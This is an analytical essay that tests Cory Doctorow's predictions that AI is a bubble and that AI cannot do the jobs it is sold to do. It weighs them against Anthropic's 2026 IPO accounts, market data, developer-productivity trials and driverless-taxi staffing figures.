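# Cory Doctorow's claims that AI is a bubble, weighed against outcomes

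## Who Cory Doctorow is and how his case against AI developed

Cory Doctorow is a Canadian science fiction novelist, journalist and digital-rights activist. Since 2023 he has argued that the AI industry is a financial bubble, that AI cannot do the jobs its makers sell it to do, and that talk of AI destroying humanity is delusion or salesmanship. His novels include *Little Brother*, *Walkaway* and *The Rapture of the Nerds*, a comedy written with Charles Stross. By his account in *Kickstarting "The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI"* (2026), he has worked for nearly 25 years at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns for civil liberties online. He also writes a column for the science fiction magazine *Locus* and publishes a newsletter, *Pluralistic*, which by his count in *Discernment* had reached 1,683 posts in late July 2026. He turns posts into speeches and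 speeches into books, so the same argument exists in several versions, some more hedged than others, and a judgment of his claims depends on which version is used.

### What it means to call AI a bubble

A bubble is a period when investors pay far more for assets than the assets' future earnings can justify. An industry can be in a bubble even if its companies survive and their products are useful.

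In *What Kind of Bubble is AI?* (2023), an essay for *Locus*, Doctorow recalled that the dotcom crash left behind cheap servers and a generation of young people who had learned to build websites at investors' expense. WorldCom, an American telecoms company, was a gigantic fraud and collapsed, but people still use the fibre-optic cable it laid. Cryptocurrency is his example of a bubble that left almost nothing useful behind, only a few programmers trained in a good language, some bad digital art and "worse Austrian economics". A company can survive a crash in its share price, and even if it fails, the public may go on using what it built. A bad product can also sell well for years, a point central to his theory of AI.

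In 2023 he held these claims with different degrees of confidence. He stated the claim about prices without qualification: "Of course AI is a bubble." His evidence was the AI billboards along the highway through Silicon Valley and the business plans that mentioned AI but didn't involve any. These are evidence of excitement, but showing that there is a bubble in the strict sense requires comparing prices with earnings. He was skeptical that paying customers could ever cover the cost of the largest models, but said he wasn't certain. He conceded that AI might have some uses. He thought accountants and radiologists might value an AI's second opinion, and he expected small models that run on ordinary computers to outlast the crash.

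### From enshittification to AI

Before he turned to AI, Doctorow was best known for the word "enshittification", his name for the way online platforms decay. He set out the stages in *Tiktok's enshittification* (January 2023). A platform is first good to its users, then abuses them to benefit its business customers, then abuses those customers to keep everything for itself, and finally dies. In *My McLuhan lecture on enshittification* (2024), he described how Facebook went through each stage.

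Facebook opened to the general public in 2006. It used investors' money to show people what their friends posted, and promised not to spy on them. People joined because their friends were there, and found it hard to leave because a few hundred friends would have had to agree on when to go and where. With its users stuck, Facebook began to favour businesses. It sold advertisers cheap advertisements, precisely targeted by spying on users, and sent publishers free traffic by showing their articles to people who had never asked for them. Once the businesses also depended on Facebook, it charged advertisers more for advertisements that fewer real people saw, and publishers had to hand over whole articles to get any readers. Users saw fewer posts from friends and more advertising. Doctorow thinks a platform in this state is brittle, because it leaves people just enough value to stay and one scandal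 can make them all leave at once.

Doctorow argues that so many platforms did this at about the same time because executives had always wanted to, and four constraints no longer stopped them: competitors, regulators, users who could install tools such as ad-blockers, and scarce engineers who could threaten to quit. In his account, competition went first, because governments from the Reagan years onward let big firms buy their rivals. The few firms left could then easily agree on what to tell regulators.

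Doctorow uses monopoly to explain both why the technology giants need AI and why their customers may put up with bad AI.

The need comes from the stock market. In a speech at the University of Washington, posted in December 2025, Doctorow compared the price-to-earnings ratios of two retailers. Investors valued each dollar of profit at $10 for Target, a mature company, and at $36 for Amazon, because they expected Amazon to keep growing. At Target's ratio, Amazon's profits would be worth 72 percent less. Google has 90 percent of the search market and cannot grow much by adding searchers, so it has to persuade investors that it will grow somewhere else.

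Doctorow argues that an invented market suits this purpose better than a real one. He told the British magazine *Red Pepper* in July 2026 (McGuirk, *Cory Doctorow*, 2026) that a firm promising to take over an existing market will hear objections from the firms already in it, while nobody disputes a promise to dominate an imaginary one. He describes cryptocurrency, NFTs (tradable certificates for digital items), the metaverse and AI as a series of such promises. In the 2024 lecture he treated Facebook's move into the metaverse as the panic of a platform near its end, but he later described it as a message to shareholders.

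A company's message to investors can become true. *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur belongs inside AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a passage about General Motors and its self-driving car company, Cruise, from Doctorow's 2026 book. He calls Cruise a gamble that investors would see an old car maker as a technology company. The jump in GM's share price might then pay for enough engineers and start-ups to turn it into a technology company.

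In a passage of the speech that the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced, Doctorow described the promise made to AI investors. Under that promise, an employer replaces a worker with AI, keeps half the worker's salary and pays the other half to the AI company.

Doctorow's theory that monopolists in saturated markets look for a new story to tell investors fits Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta fairly well. It fits OpenAI and Anthropic less well because, although they also need investors, neither had a saturated market to escape from.

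Doctorow argues that bad AI can sell for the same reason that Facebook could get worse. Customers with few alternatives will accept lower quality, so a dominant firm can replace its staff with inferior software and keep its sales. In *AI solipsists and AI cynics* (2026), he argued that the whole industry rests on this premise. If he is right, his claim is harder to check, because strong AI revenue is no longer good evidence that AI works. But his argument also implies that firms should replace people with inferior AI mostly where customers have nowhere else to go, and much less where a rival could win those customers by keeping its staff.

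### Why investors who doubt AI still buy it

Doctorow finds none of the industry's stories to investors plausible, so he has to explain why investors have put in so much money. His earlier answer was that many billionaires do not regard other people as fully real, and so find it easy to believe that a chatbot could do those people's work. In the July 2026 post he kept that answer but said it was only part of the explanation.

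Doctorow added a group of investors who do not believe in AI but expect others to. The idea comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who likened the stock market to a beauty contest in which judges win by picking the face that the other judges will pick. An investor in such a market buys what others are about to buy and sells before they change their minds. Doctorow says these investors need to judge whether a salesman can convince employers that AI can do their workers' jobs, and that it hardly matters whether AI can do them. In a post of August 2026 he compared this to betting that the podcaster Joe Rogan can sell peptides to desperate young men, where the investor judges the sales potential and can ignore the peptides themselves.

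Parts of Doctorow's argument are easy to test. Company reports show whether the big technology firms had stopped growing when they turned to AI, and market data show whether investors pay a premium for AI plans. Testing the claim about monopoly and quality takes more work, because it means comparing industries. The beauty contest is the hardest part to test, because share prices rise the same way whether buyers believe in AI or only expect others to buy, and motives seldom come out except in court papers or leaked messages. Keynes was also describing stock markets in general. His contest can explain how a bubble lasts once prices are too high, but showing that they are too high takes separate evidence.

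### The writings in order

- December 2023: in the *Locus* essay, and in a newsletter post with the same title, *What kind of bubble is AI?*, Doctorow called AI a bubble and asked what would be worth salvaging afterwards.
- September 2025: in a lecture at Cornell University, which he called his first speech about AI, and in the post that followed, *The real (economic) AI apocalypse is nigh* (2025), he said that AI companies "can't be profitable" and that a crash was "already locked in".
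- June 2026: he published *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, named after his term for a worker who has to serve a machine at the machine's pace, and argued, as Rozenshtein, Klonick and colleagues (2026), in *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, summarise it, that the investment bubble matters more than what the technology can do.
- 17 September 2026: in *On the sincerity of AI bosses* (2026) he accepted that some AI executives sincerely believe a superintelligence is coming, and said they share their boardrooms with cynics who use the belief to sell shares.
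- 3 November 2026: in *Separable* (2026) he placed the industry's recent results in mathematics among the "extremely flash demos" that keep investors' money coming.
- 30 November 2026: he published *Personal computing* (2026) under a summary line that reads "Vibe coding fixes all the things", vibe coding being the practice of having a chatbot write software from a plain description, and then asks where the next open-source developers will come from.

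Doctorow's tone on the AI business hardened over these three years. In 2023 he was skeptical but not certain. By September 2025 he was saying that profit was impossible, and in July 2026 he wrote of an "imminent bubble-pop".

Doctorow sounds friendlier about AI's usefulness than he used to. In *Discernment* he described checking his posts for typing errors with a chatbot that runs on his own computer, and he defended the habit at length against readers who scold him for it. He also said that, as far as he could tell, a conversation between ChatGPT and the mathematician Terence Tao was very impressive. The headline of Jain (2026), in the *Washington Monthly*, was *Cory Doctorow Is Making Peace with AI*. He would probably reject that description, since he says he has known from his first encounter with such chatbots that they can help people who already understand a subject. The 2023 essay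 partly supports him, though its examples were second opinions for professionals and not anything he used himself. But days after *Discernment*, in *Why businesses lie about AI* (2026), he said the evidence that AI is changing everything is thin.

Doctorow still says that AI is a bubble, and he still expects it to leave something useful behind when it bursts. He also still dismisses superintelligence, which he described as a fantasy of foolish policymakers in 2023 and as the belief of a cult in September 2026.

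### How to score the claims

A claim counts as borne out if what Doctorow described has happened, and for the reason he gave. It is contradicted if something his words rule out has happened. It is open if it can be clearly tested but events have not yet settled it. Some claims are too vague to score because no event could settle them. "Every bubble pops eventually" is one, because it is close to true by definition.

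Doctorow seldom dates his predictions, so a market that is still standing in December 2026 does not refute him. But stock markets have bad years whatever happens in AI, and anyone who forecasts a crash without a date can wait for one. A crash should therefore count in his favour only if it happens the way he said at Cornell it would, with investors failing to get a return and cutting off the money. The closest he has come to a deadline is "nigh", in the title of the Cornell post of September 2025, and "imminent", in July 2026. December 2026 is still early to hold him to those words, but it would be fair to do so after two or three years.

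Other claims can be tested without a date. He wrote in 2025 that each new customer deepens the losses, and company accounts can show whether that is true. His phrase "can't be profitable" is so broad that a single AI company with lasting profits would contradict it.

Doctorow also does not give probabilities, so his predictions cannot be graded the way forecasting tournaments often grade them, by the gap between the stated probability and what happened. The fair substitute is to grade each claim by how confidently he worded it. A flat "can't" earns full credit if it is right and full blame if it is wrong, while "I am skeptical" earns a little of either.

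Doctorow opened a *Guardian* essay in January 2026 by saying that he does not predict the future. The essay ran under the headline *AI companies will fail. We can salvage something from the wreckage*. In an August 2026 interview with the Australian broadcaster ABC, republished as ChinaTechNews' *Cory Doctorow thinks tech executives' story about AI is not an inevitability* (2026), the interviewer reminded him that he calls science fiction writers "lousy at predicting the future". He did not object, and replied that the point of good science fiction is to ask whom a gadget does things for and whom it does things to.

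The disclaimer is a reason to be lenient about timing, but Doctorow's predictions should still be checked against outcomes because he asks people to act on them. At Cornell, he told one of the people in charge of the university's AI strategy to plan for a future in which the chips that run AI sell for ten cents on the dollar. A university that waited because of this advice would be worse off if he was wrong.

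Doctorow should answer for his own words rather than editors' versions of them, though the two can be close. Futurism's *Cory Doctorow Says the AI Industry Is About to Collapse* reported on the Cornell post, and its headline is only slightly stronger than his own title, in which he called the economic apocalypse "nigh". The post gives no date for the crash.

Some of his claims are also in tension. In May 2026 Doctorow warned that when the bubble bursts, the chatbots that have replaced workers will shut down and nobody will be left to do those necessary jobs. In August he wrote that if Donald Trump had a country's chatbots switched off tomorrow, its ministries and corporations would carry on as before. Both can be true only if employers have so far replaced very few people whose work is necessary, which is not how he usually describes the present. The two claims need separate scores, and evidence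 that supports one will usually count against the other.

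## Can AI companies earn back what they spend?

Doctorow first made his business case against AI as a sum. In the *Locus* essay of December 2023 he sorted paying customers into three groups and asked whether their money would keep the largest models running. As an inequality, his test is:

L + R + Q ≥ S + D + T

L is what people pay for uses where mistakes hardly matter, such as pictures of their role-playing game characters. R is what customers who accept the risk pay for uses where mistakes do matter. Q is what careful customers pay to do better work at a higher cost, such as a hospital that pays for AI to double-check its X-rays. On the other side, S is the cost of running the servers, D the cost of acquiring, cleaning and labelling data, and T the cost of training new models. If the left side comes to less than the right, Doctorow wrote, "that's it for the commercial Big AI sector".

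Doctorow expected AI companies to earn less than they spend, though he wasn't certain. In the newsletter version of the essay, he placed applications on a grid by how much customers would pay and how many errors they would tolerate. Teenagers might pay $10 a month for fantasy art and spammers $500 a month for filler text, and neither would mind mistakes. Driverless cars and automated radiology were worth far more, but their mistakes could kill someone. He couldn't think of any use that was both low-stakes and lucrative.

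Software did not fit any category in the grid. Programmers can run and test what a model writes before anyone depends on it, so many errors do little harm, and employers pay well for programming. *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* (Landymore, 2026) describes sales to businesses, especially of coding tools, as the industry's most promising source of income. The code's quality matters less here, because the *Locus* test is only whether customers pay.

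The calculation also leaves out the money investors have already put in, so a company can pass the test, keep its servers running for decades and still never repay them.

### The harder claims of September 2025

By the Cornell post, Doctorow had dropped his caution. His claims that AI companies "can't be profitable" and that a crash was "already locked in" rested on unit economics, meaning what a company gains or loses on each additional customer. Amazon and the early web companies lost money at first but did better with every customer they added. In AI, he wrote, each new customer increases the loss, and each generation of models costs far more than the last. He credited his phrase for this to Ed Zitron, a newsletter writer and podcaster who covers AI companies' finances.

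His other evidence was about where the money came from. By his account, Microsoft gave OpenAI free use of its servers, OpenAI reported this as a $10 billion investment, and Microsoft booked $10 billion of revenue when OpenAI used them. The chip maker Nvidia invested in data-centre companies that spent the money on Nvidia chips. Some data-centre companies then borrowed against their chips, although these lose value very quickly.

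He also took two revenue thresholds from the *Wall Street Journal*. David Cahn of Sequoia, a venture capital firm, said AI companies would have to sell $800 billion of services over the life of the data centres and chips that existed then. The consultancy Bain put the revenue needed at $2 trillion by 2030, more than Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia took in together.

### Anthropic's accounts

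In 2025, outsiders had to rely mostly on leaks to argue about these claims. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a prospectus for its stock-market flotation, and on 2 November it added unaudited third-quarter results. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $16.96 billion, about twelve times the figure a year earlier, and an operating loss of $567 million. Operating costs were therefore $17.5 billion, and revenue covered about 97 percent of them. The first-quarter row below comes from subtracting the second quarter from the half-year totals.

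| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating result | Revenue as a share of operating costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | loss of $1.7 billion | 74% |
| Second | $11.6 billion | profit of $1.0 billion | 109% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | loss of $0.6 billion | 97% |

The third-quarter costs include $5.0 billion of computing power ("compute") that Anthropic rented at short notice and at high prices. They also include a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. The *Locus* sum includes no comparable charge, and without the $2.0 billion, revenue would have covered about 109 percent of costs. On that basis, Anthropic passed the test in the second and third quarters.

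Anthropic prefers an adjusted margin that also leaves out employees' pay in shares. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives that margin as 15 percent, down from 19 percent in the second quarter. The adjustment makes the company look more profitable by leaving out a real cost, which existing shareholders bear.

Anthropic's net loss for the quarter, $23.3 billion, is a poor guide to the business. The research firm Sacra traces $21.9 billion of it to changes in the value of convertible notes and other financing. Convertible notes are loans that turn into shares, so the amount Anthropic owes on paper rises with its value. Doctorow's picture of companies setting fire to other people's money fits Anthropic badly, because the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

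### The dispute over the second-quarter profit

In May 2026, Anthropic was forecasting an operating profit of $559 million for the second quarter. Before the company reported that profit, Zitron (2026) attributed it to a discount on compute from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, in *Anthropic Is Not Profitable Unless You Remove Its Costs*. The blog post *Anthropic is profitable for a specific quarter* quotes him as saying that the compute costs $15 billion a year and that the discount fell in exactly the months Anthropic was advertising to investors.

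The actual profit, $974 million, was larger than forecast, but his objection still applies. At $15 billion a year, the compute would cost $3.75 billion a quarter, so a discount of about 26% could account for the whole profit. In *Just say no to Anthropic's IPO*, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) likewise allows for at most one profitable quarter, which he calls "anomalous" and "heavily subsidized".

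Gruber (2026) went further in *Anthropic's IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, predicting that Anthropic would leak claims of profit to the press but never put them in writing. Four weeks later, the company reported the operating profit in its public prospectus.

One subsidised quarter cannot show that a business makes lasting profits. But in the third quarter, Anthropic's costs were inflated because it paid extra for short-term compute, and its revenue still came close to covering all of them.

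### Does each new customer deepen the loss?

Doctorow had some support for this claim when he made it. Zitron, in *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services*, reported that Anthropic spent $2.66 billion on Amazon's servers in the first nine months of 2025, against estimated revenue of $2.55 billion. Anthropic's prospectus later also supported the claim. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, gives revenue in the last quarter of 2025 as only 0.69 times the cost of compute.

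By the second quarter of 2026 the ratio was 2.08. The company's revenue more than doubled in three months, and its operating result improved by $2.6 billion. If each customer had added to the loss, the company should have lost much more. The compute bill also covers work other than answering customers, such as training models. A company that spends heavily on training can therefore earn money on each customer and still lose money overall, in which case it needs more customers.

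Estimates of what Anthropic earns on each sale vary widely. *Anthropic expects a second adjusted profit as its IPO nears* (Dina, 2026) reports a margin of 80 percent, excluding training costs. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), written before the accounts came out, estimated a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service) of about 44 percent. Both figures contradict Doctorow's claim in Anthropic's case.

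The third-quarter results supported Doctorow's case more. The ratio of revenue to compute spending fell to 1.72, which implies that compute cost about $9.9 billion, up from $5.6 billion. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion and compute spending by about $4.3 billion, leaving only 20 cents of each new dollar of revenue for everything else. Nolan says price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue growth by about $600 million. If competition keeps pushing prices down while each model costs more to train, Doctorow could still be right about the industry, but for a different reason from the one he gave.

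The claim that AI "can't be profitable" remains unsettled, though it looks much weaker than it did in 2025. In *Russell's Teapot*, a working paper that cites Doctorow, the economist Storm still describes AI firms as "light-years away" from profit on language models. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's second-quarter results, or with the $3.45 billion of cash that Tully says the company had left over from operations and investment in the first half of the year. But in a passage that Marcus reproduces, Anthropic warned investors that it expects its losses to continue.

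Uber shows the risk of declaring a company hopeless too early. In 2023 Doctorow described it as losing money on every ride and bound to fail like WeWork, the office-rental company that had just gone bankrupt. Uber then reported an operating profit of about $1.1 billion for 2023, its first for a full year. It had raised fares and cut what drivers kept, as he complained at the time. Riders had few other apps to turn to, though, while Anthropic's customers have more choice. Zitron, in *Why Are We Still Doing This?*, rejects the comparison and calls Uber "a completely different business".

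OpenAI might be a better test of Doctorow's claim than Anthropic, since it was his main example, but its accounts are still private and Anthropic's results cannot substitute for them. OpenAI has confidentially filed a draft prospectus, and Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"*, expects it to go public in 2027.

### The bills still to come

Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion over about two decades, nearly all on compute and infrastructure. At the third-quarter rate, its revenue is $68 billion a year, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) puts the amount due in the next 12 months at $70 billion.

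The next year looks manageable for Anthropic. If it bought no other compute and its remaining costs, excluding donations, held steady, it would need roughly $93 billion in revenue to avoid a loss that year. That is 37 percent above its third-quarter pace, and revenue grew 47 percent in that quarter. It also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit.

Later years are harder to judge. Tully found that 70 percent of $630 billion in infrastructure contracts was non-cancellable, so Anthropic must pay that share even if it has no customers for the capacity. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected compute payments not included in the $895.4 billion. Williams (2026) concludes in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that annual revenue has to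 reach the hundreds of billions, and sees a real chance that demand for Claude is close to its limit.

Fourth-quarter results will help show where growth is heading. Mowshowitz expects it to pick up again, while Zitron, in a post that Marcus reproduces, says data from Ramp, a corporate card company, suggest it could slow by as much as half.

The economist Baker (2026), in *It's the Silly Season on Wall Street*, mocks investors who value Anthropic at a multiple of its revenue without considering what it costs to earn that revenue. He is right that a valuation should account for costs, but his illustrative bill of $300 billion a year is more than four times the amount due in the coming year.

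### Circular deals and paying customers

The circular deals that Doctorow described have grown, and they make a crash more dangerous. Amazon owns shares in Anthropic and also sells it compute. *Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX's AI Profit* (Parekh, 2026) lists about $110 billion in commitments by Anthropic to buy compute from Amazon. When new investors paid more for Anthropic shares, Amazon recorded a gain of about $50.5 billion in one quarter, according to a filing quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. If Anthropic failed, Amazon would lose both that gain and a very large customer. Lenders who hold chips as security would find many borrowers selling the same chips at once.

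The circular deals don't show that the revenue is fake. They would have to account for most of it, and Anthropic has many outside customers. Sacra counts more than 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 in a year, for a total of $26.1 billion, and about 40 million smaller ones. But some of the large customers are start-ups that depend on investors' money, and sales to them could disappear in a crash. One is Cursor, which makes programming tools and was Anthropic's largest customer in 2025, according to Zitron.

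Doctorow also distrusts the demand for AI because he thinks it has to be forced on workers. In *The AI bubble isn't like the internet bubble* (Doctorow, May 2026), he wrote that nobody had to force-feed office workers the web, and recalled how they used to smuggle useful technology past their IT departments. They brought in Apple II computers to run the spreadsheet VisiCalc, and later used Hotmail to get around a ban on email attachments.

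Anthropic's sales figures don't show whether workers wanted the software or managers imposed it. However, Landymore reports that employers have set tighter limits on AI spending after some very large bills, including one of $500 million in a single month. An employer has little need to cap the use of a tool that its staff avoid. Some firms may push AI on reluctant workers while others ration it, but forced use alone is a poor explanation for bills of that size.

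The industry is still far below both thresholds. Anthropic's $68 billion a year would contribute a lot toward Cahn's $800 billion if the chips last about five years. But his figure covered only 2025's equipment, and Landymore cites estimates that spending on AI infrastructure is now up to $800 billion a year. Bain's $2 trillion is further off. PitchBook calculated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 to justify its May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, and even that would be only about a fifth of Bain's figure.

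### What share prices can show

Share prices rose for most of the time that Doctorow was calling AI a bubble. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite rose from about 15,000 at the end of 2023 to about 22,500 in late September 2025, when he published the Cornell post. In June 2026, SpaceX went public at a valuation of $1.75 trillion. That month, Doctorow told Salon (2026) that the bubble had grown from $700 billion to $1.4 trillion within a year.

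Technology shares did badly in the autumn. Google lost half a trillion dollars of market value in one day in October, after its search advertising grew more slowly than predicted. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reported that US indexes were at seven-month lows when Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November.

Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering totalled 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*, 2026). On 24 November they fell below $83 for the first time (Dina, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, 2026), which left anyone who had bought at the opening price down a quarter within a week.

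Anthropic's stock may have fallen for reasons other than the start of the crash Doctorow predicted. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) lists other setbacks that month, including the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive in a scandal and election wins for politicians who oppose data centres. Doctorow also said investors would cut off the money, but they provided $93.5 billion in November.

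Whether AI shares are overpriced depends on future earnings, which nobody knows yet. On its first day of trading, Anthropic had a market value of more than $1.3 trillion, about 19 times its yearly revenue. That may prove cheap if revenue grows fivefold, or absurdly expensive if it stalls. A fall in the price wouldn't prove that the shares had been overpriced. In *The Conflation Problem*, a reply to Doctorow, Pellon (2026) notes that Amazon's shares fell 95 percent in the dotcom crash, from $113 to $5.51. Amazon is now worth about $2 trillion, so even people who bought at the peak and held on did very well. Most dotcom investors did not own Amazon, though, and for them the prices of 1999 were too high.

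Landymore reports that Gary Gensler, the former head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, has looked at the scale of the spending and agrees with Doctorow that AI is "already a bubble". Some of Doctorow's sharper critics also agree. *The "dogshit economics" of AI according to Cory Doctorow* accepts that this bubble is larger than any before it, but disputes his economics. It argues that most listed "AI companies" also have other businesses, so the stock market depends less on AI profits than he suggests. Google and Microsoft, for example, would still have search advertising and office software to sell if they lost everything they have spent on AI.

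Pellon adds that fraud, overpricing and the usefulness of a technology are separate issues. American online sales grew from $27.6 billion in 2000 to $86.3 billion in 2005, despite the dot-com crash. The critics' best argument is therefore that Doctorow didn't need his claim about unit economics, since a company can earn money on every customer while its shares are priced at twice what they are worth. By tying the bubble to the claim that AI companies can never make a profit, he gave his opponents an easy way to dismiss a warning that may well be right.

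### What a crash would leave behind

The clearest difference between Doctorow's two kinds of bubble is what remains after the bankruptcies. WorldCom left its fibre, while Enron, the energy trader that collapsed in 2001, left nothing useful in his view. By his own account, AI hardware would be of little use after a crash, because the chips become obsolete almost as soon as they are installed, whereas fibre can last for decades in the ground. The buildings and their power supply would last longer than the chips.

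Doctorow expects the large models to be shut down, because even a buyer who got one for almost nothing would face an enormous electricity bill. That was a reasonable worry in 2023. Anthropic's revenue is now 1.72 times its compute bill, including training. A buyer who stopped training new models would have even lower costs and could keep serving paying customers at a profit unless prices also collapsed. A crash would more likely prevent the next generation of models, because investors would no longer pay to train it.

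Doctorow also predicted in 2023 that the small models he expected to outlast a crash would stop getting much better, because they derive from large models that nobody would be paying for. There hasn't been a crash, so this prediction remains untested. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have kept improving. The best now come from Chinese companies and trail the leading closed models by some months, and Landymore reports that businesses mix in cheaper Chinese models to save money. Many of the strongest are too big for a home computer, but any company with a data centre can run them. A Wall Street crash would not necessarily cut off the Chinese companies' funding, so they could keep releasing new open-weight models after American investors had stopped paying for large ones.

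## Can AI do the jobs it is sold to do?

Doctorow thinks that AI can help people do their jobs but can't do the jobs for them, and that employers will replace them with it anyway. He argued in his 2023 *Locus* essay that language models make mistakes and state them confidently, so a person, the "human in the loop", has to review their output wherever an error could hurt someone. A careful radiologist, for example, would spend as long on each X-ray as before, then compare her judgment with the AI's and look again if they differed. The hospital would catch more tumours but pay more for each scan. AI companies, however, promise investors that customers will do more work with fewer people, rather than better work at a higher price. In his view, that leaves nobody enough time to check properly.

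In the newsletter version, Doctorow wrote that the people who remain to watch the machine stop noticing when it is wrong, because it is usually right, and end up just pressing the OK button. He calls this automation blindness. In his *Guardian* essay of January 2026, he imagined a salesman who tells a hospital chain to fire nine out of ten radiologists and split the savings of $20 million a year with the AI company. The remaining radiologists would sign every diagnosis and take the blame for any tumour the AI misses.

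His other example was Cruise, which had just taken its self-driving cars off the streets of San Francisco after one of them dragged a pedestrian 20 feet. Cruise had 1.5 workers for every car. By his account, these were technicians who earned more than the badly paid driver each car replaced.

Many people still enjoy using AI. In *LLMs are slot-machines*, Doctorow wrote that users' accounts differ so much that they could be describing two different products. He explains that some users are centaurs, who choose and direct a machine's help, while others are the reverse centaurs of his book's title, who have to serve a machine.

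*Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox* (2025) gives examples of a reverse centaur and a centaur. The publisher Hearst had put out a summer reading guide full of books that did not exist. The journalist Jason Koebler found that one freelancer had written nearly all of the 64-page supplement, which would normally take dozens of writers, editors and fact-checkers. Doctorow concluded that the freelancer was a reverse centaur, paid to take the blame for a chatbot's mistakes. He gave himself as the example of a centaur. He wanted to quote a podcast but couldn't remember which one, so he used Whisper, a free speech-to-text model, to transcribe 30 hours of audio on his laptop. He then searched the text for the line and played the recording to confirm it.

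Pellon objects that Doctorow never explains why a financial bubble would be evidence about whether the technology works. Doctorow's best reply is the argument about checking, because it would hold even if AI shares were cheap.

### When checking is quicker than doing

The radiology example has a hidden premise, which is that checking a piece of work takes about as long as doing it. Let U be the time a job takes unaided, C the time it takes to check the AI's version, f the fraction of AI versions that fail the check, and R the time it takes to redo a failed one. On average, AI saves time when:

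C + fR < U

Two invented examples show how much AI's time savings depend on checking time. If a task takes 60 minutes to do and 60 minutes to check, AI cannot save any time on it, even if it never makes a mistake. Now suppose a 60-minute task takes only 10 minutes to check, AI fails 20 percent of the time, and each failure takes 60 minutes to redo. The task then takes an average of 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 22 minutes with AI. AI would save time on this task as long as it failed less than about 83 percent of the time.

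Doctorow's podcast search worked because he had to verify only a few seconds of the 30 hours of audio he needed to search.

The formula leaves out mistakes that the checker misses, and these are the best reason to take his warning seriously. In the 22-minute example, AI saves 38 minutes per task. If one task in a hundred had a missed error that took more than 63 hours to fix, those repairs would use up all the time saved. Employers can also cut the time allowed for a task by more than AI saves. If a manager allows 12 minutes for a task that takes 22 on average, the worker becomes a reverse centaur even though the tool is useful.

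### Software and freelance work

Programmers can often check code by running it. Defector's *What gets left out of math's new era* calls coding the model case of work with checkable, correctable answers. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) described how Claude translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, into the programming language Rust in 11 days with one engineer supervising. The original had about 535,000 lines, or nearly 49,000 for each day of the project, far more than anyone could read carefully. But programmers can check a rewrite by testing whether the old and new programs give the same results on the same inputs, as they should.

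In most programming, there is no older version to check the new code against, and tests only catch the faults that somebody thought to test for. The research group METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks on projects they knew well. When METR allowed AI, the developers took 19 percent longer, although they believed it had made them 20 percent faster. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, so they spent a lot of time on code they threw away. In a follow-up published in February 2026, METR estimated that developers from the original trial now took 18 percent less time with AI, with a range from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. Some developers had by then stopped submitting tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the follow-up probably missed some of the benefit.

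*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested a wider range of work by giving AI agents real freelance projects and counting how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for two other leading models.

The best agent therefore still fails most of these projects, but the improvement makes AI more likely to save time. By the formula, at a 2.5 percent success rate, AI saves time on a 30-hour project only if the customer can check the result in under 45 minutes. At 41.3 percent, the limit is more than 12 hours, even if someone has to redo every failed project from scratch.

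Doctorow worries more about what happens to code after it seems to work. He regards code as a liability because someone has to maintain it, so a machine that writes far more code adds greatly to that liability. World of Weird Things' *Cory Doctorow stumbles into the paradox of code* (2026) criticises him but accepts that piling new code on old causes trouble, and that AI can make it much worse. In *The difference between "today's task" and "accretive work"* (July 2026), Doctorow quoted an aviation programmer who had to approve AI-written code: "I just don't think anyone should ever fly again." One anonymous programmer's account cannot show how common this is, but it is what Doctorow's argument predicts for a job in which employers have cut the time for checking and a missed error can kill people.

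### Driverless taxis and radiology

In 2023 Doctorow wrote that cars were "nowhere near driving themselves". General Motors stopped funding Cruise's driverless taxis in December 2024, but Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, kept expanding. By February 2026 Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. That month it told Senator Edward Markey that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars.

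These assistants give guidance when a car's software flags a difficult situation, so nobody has to watch every car all the time, and human help costs much less than a driver would. Cruise's figure of 1.5 also seems to include other operations staff. The company said in November 2023 that it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars.

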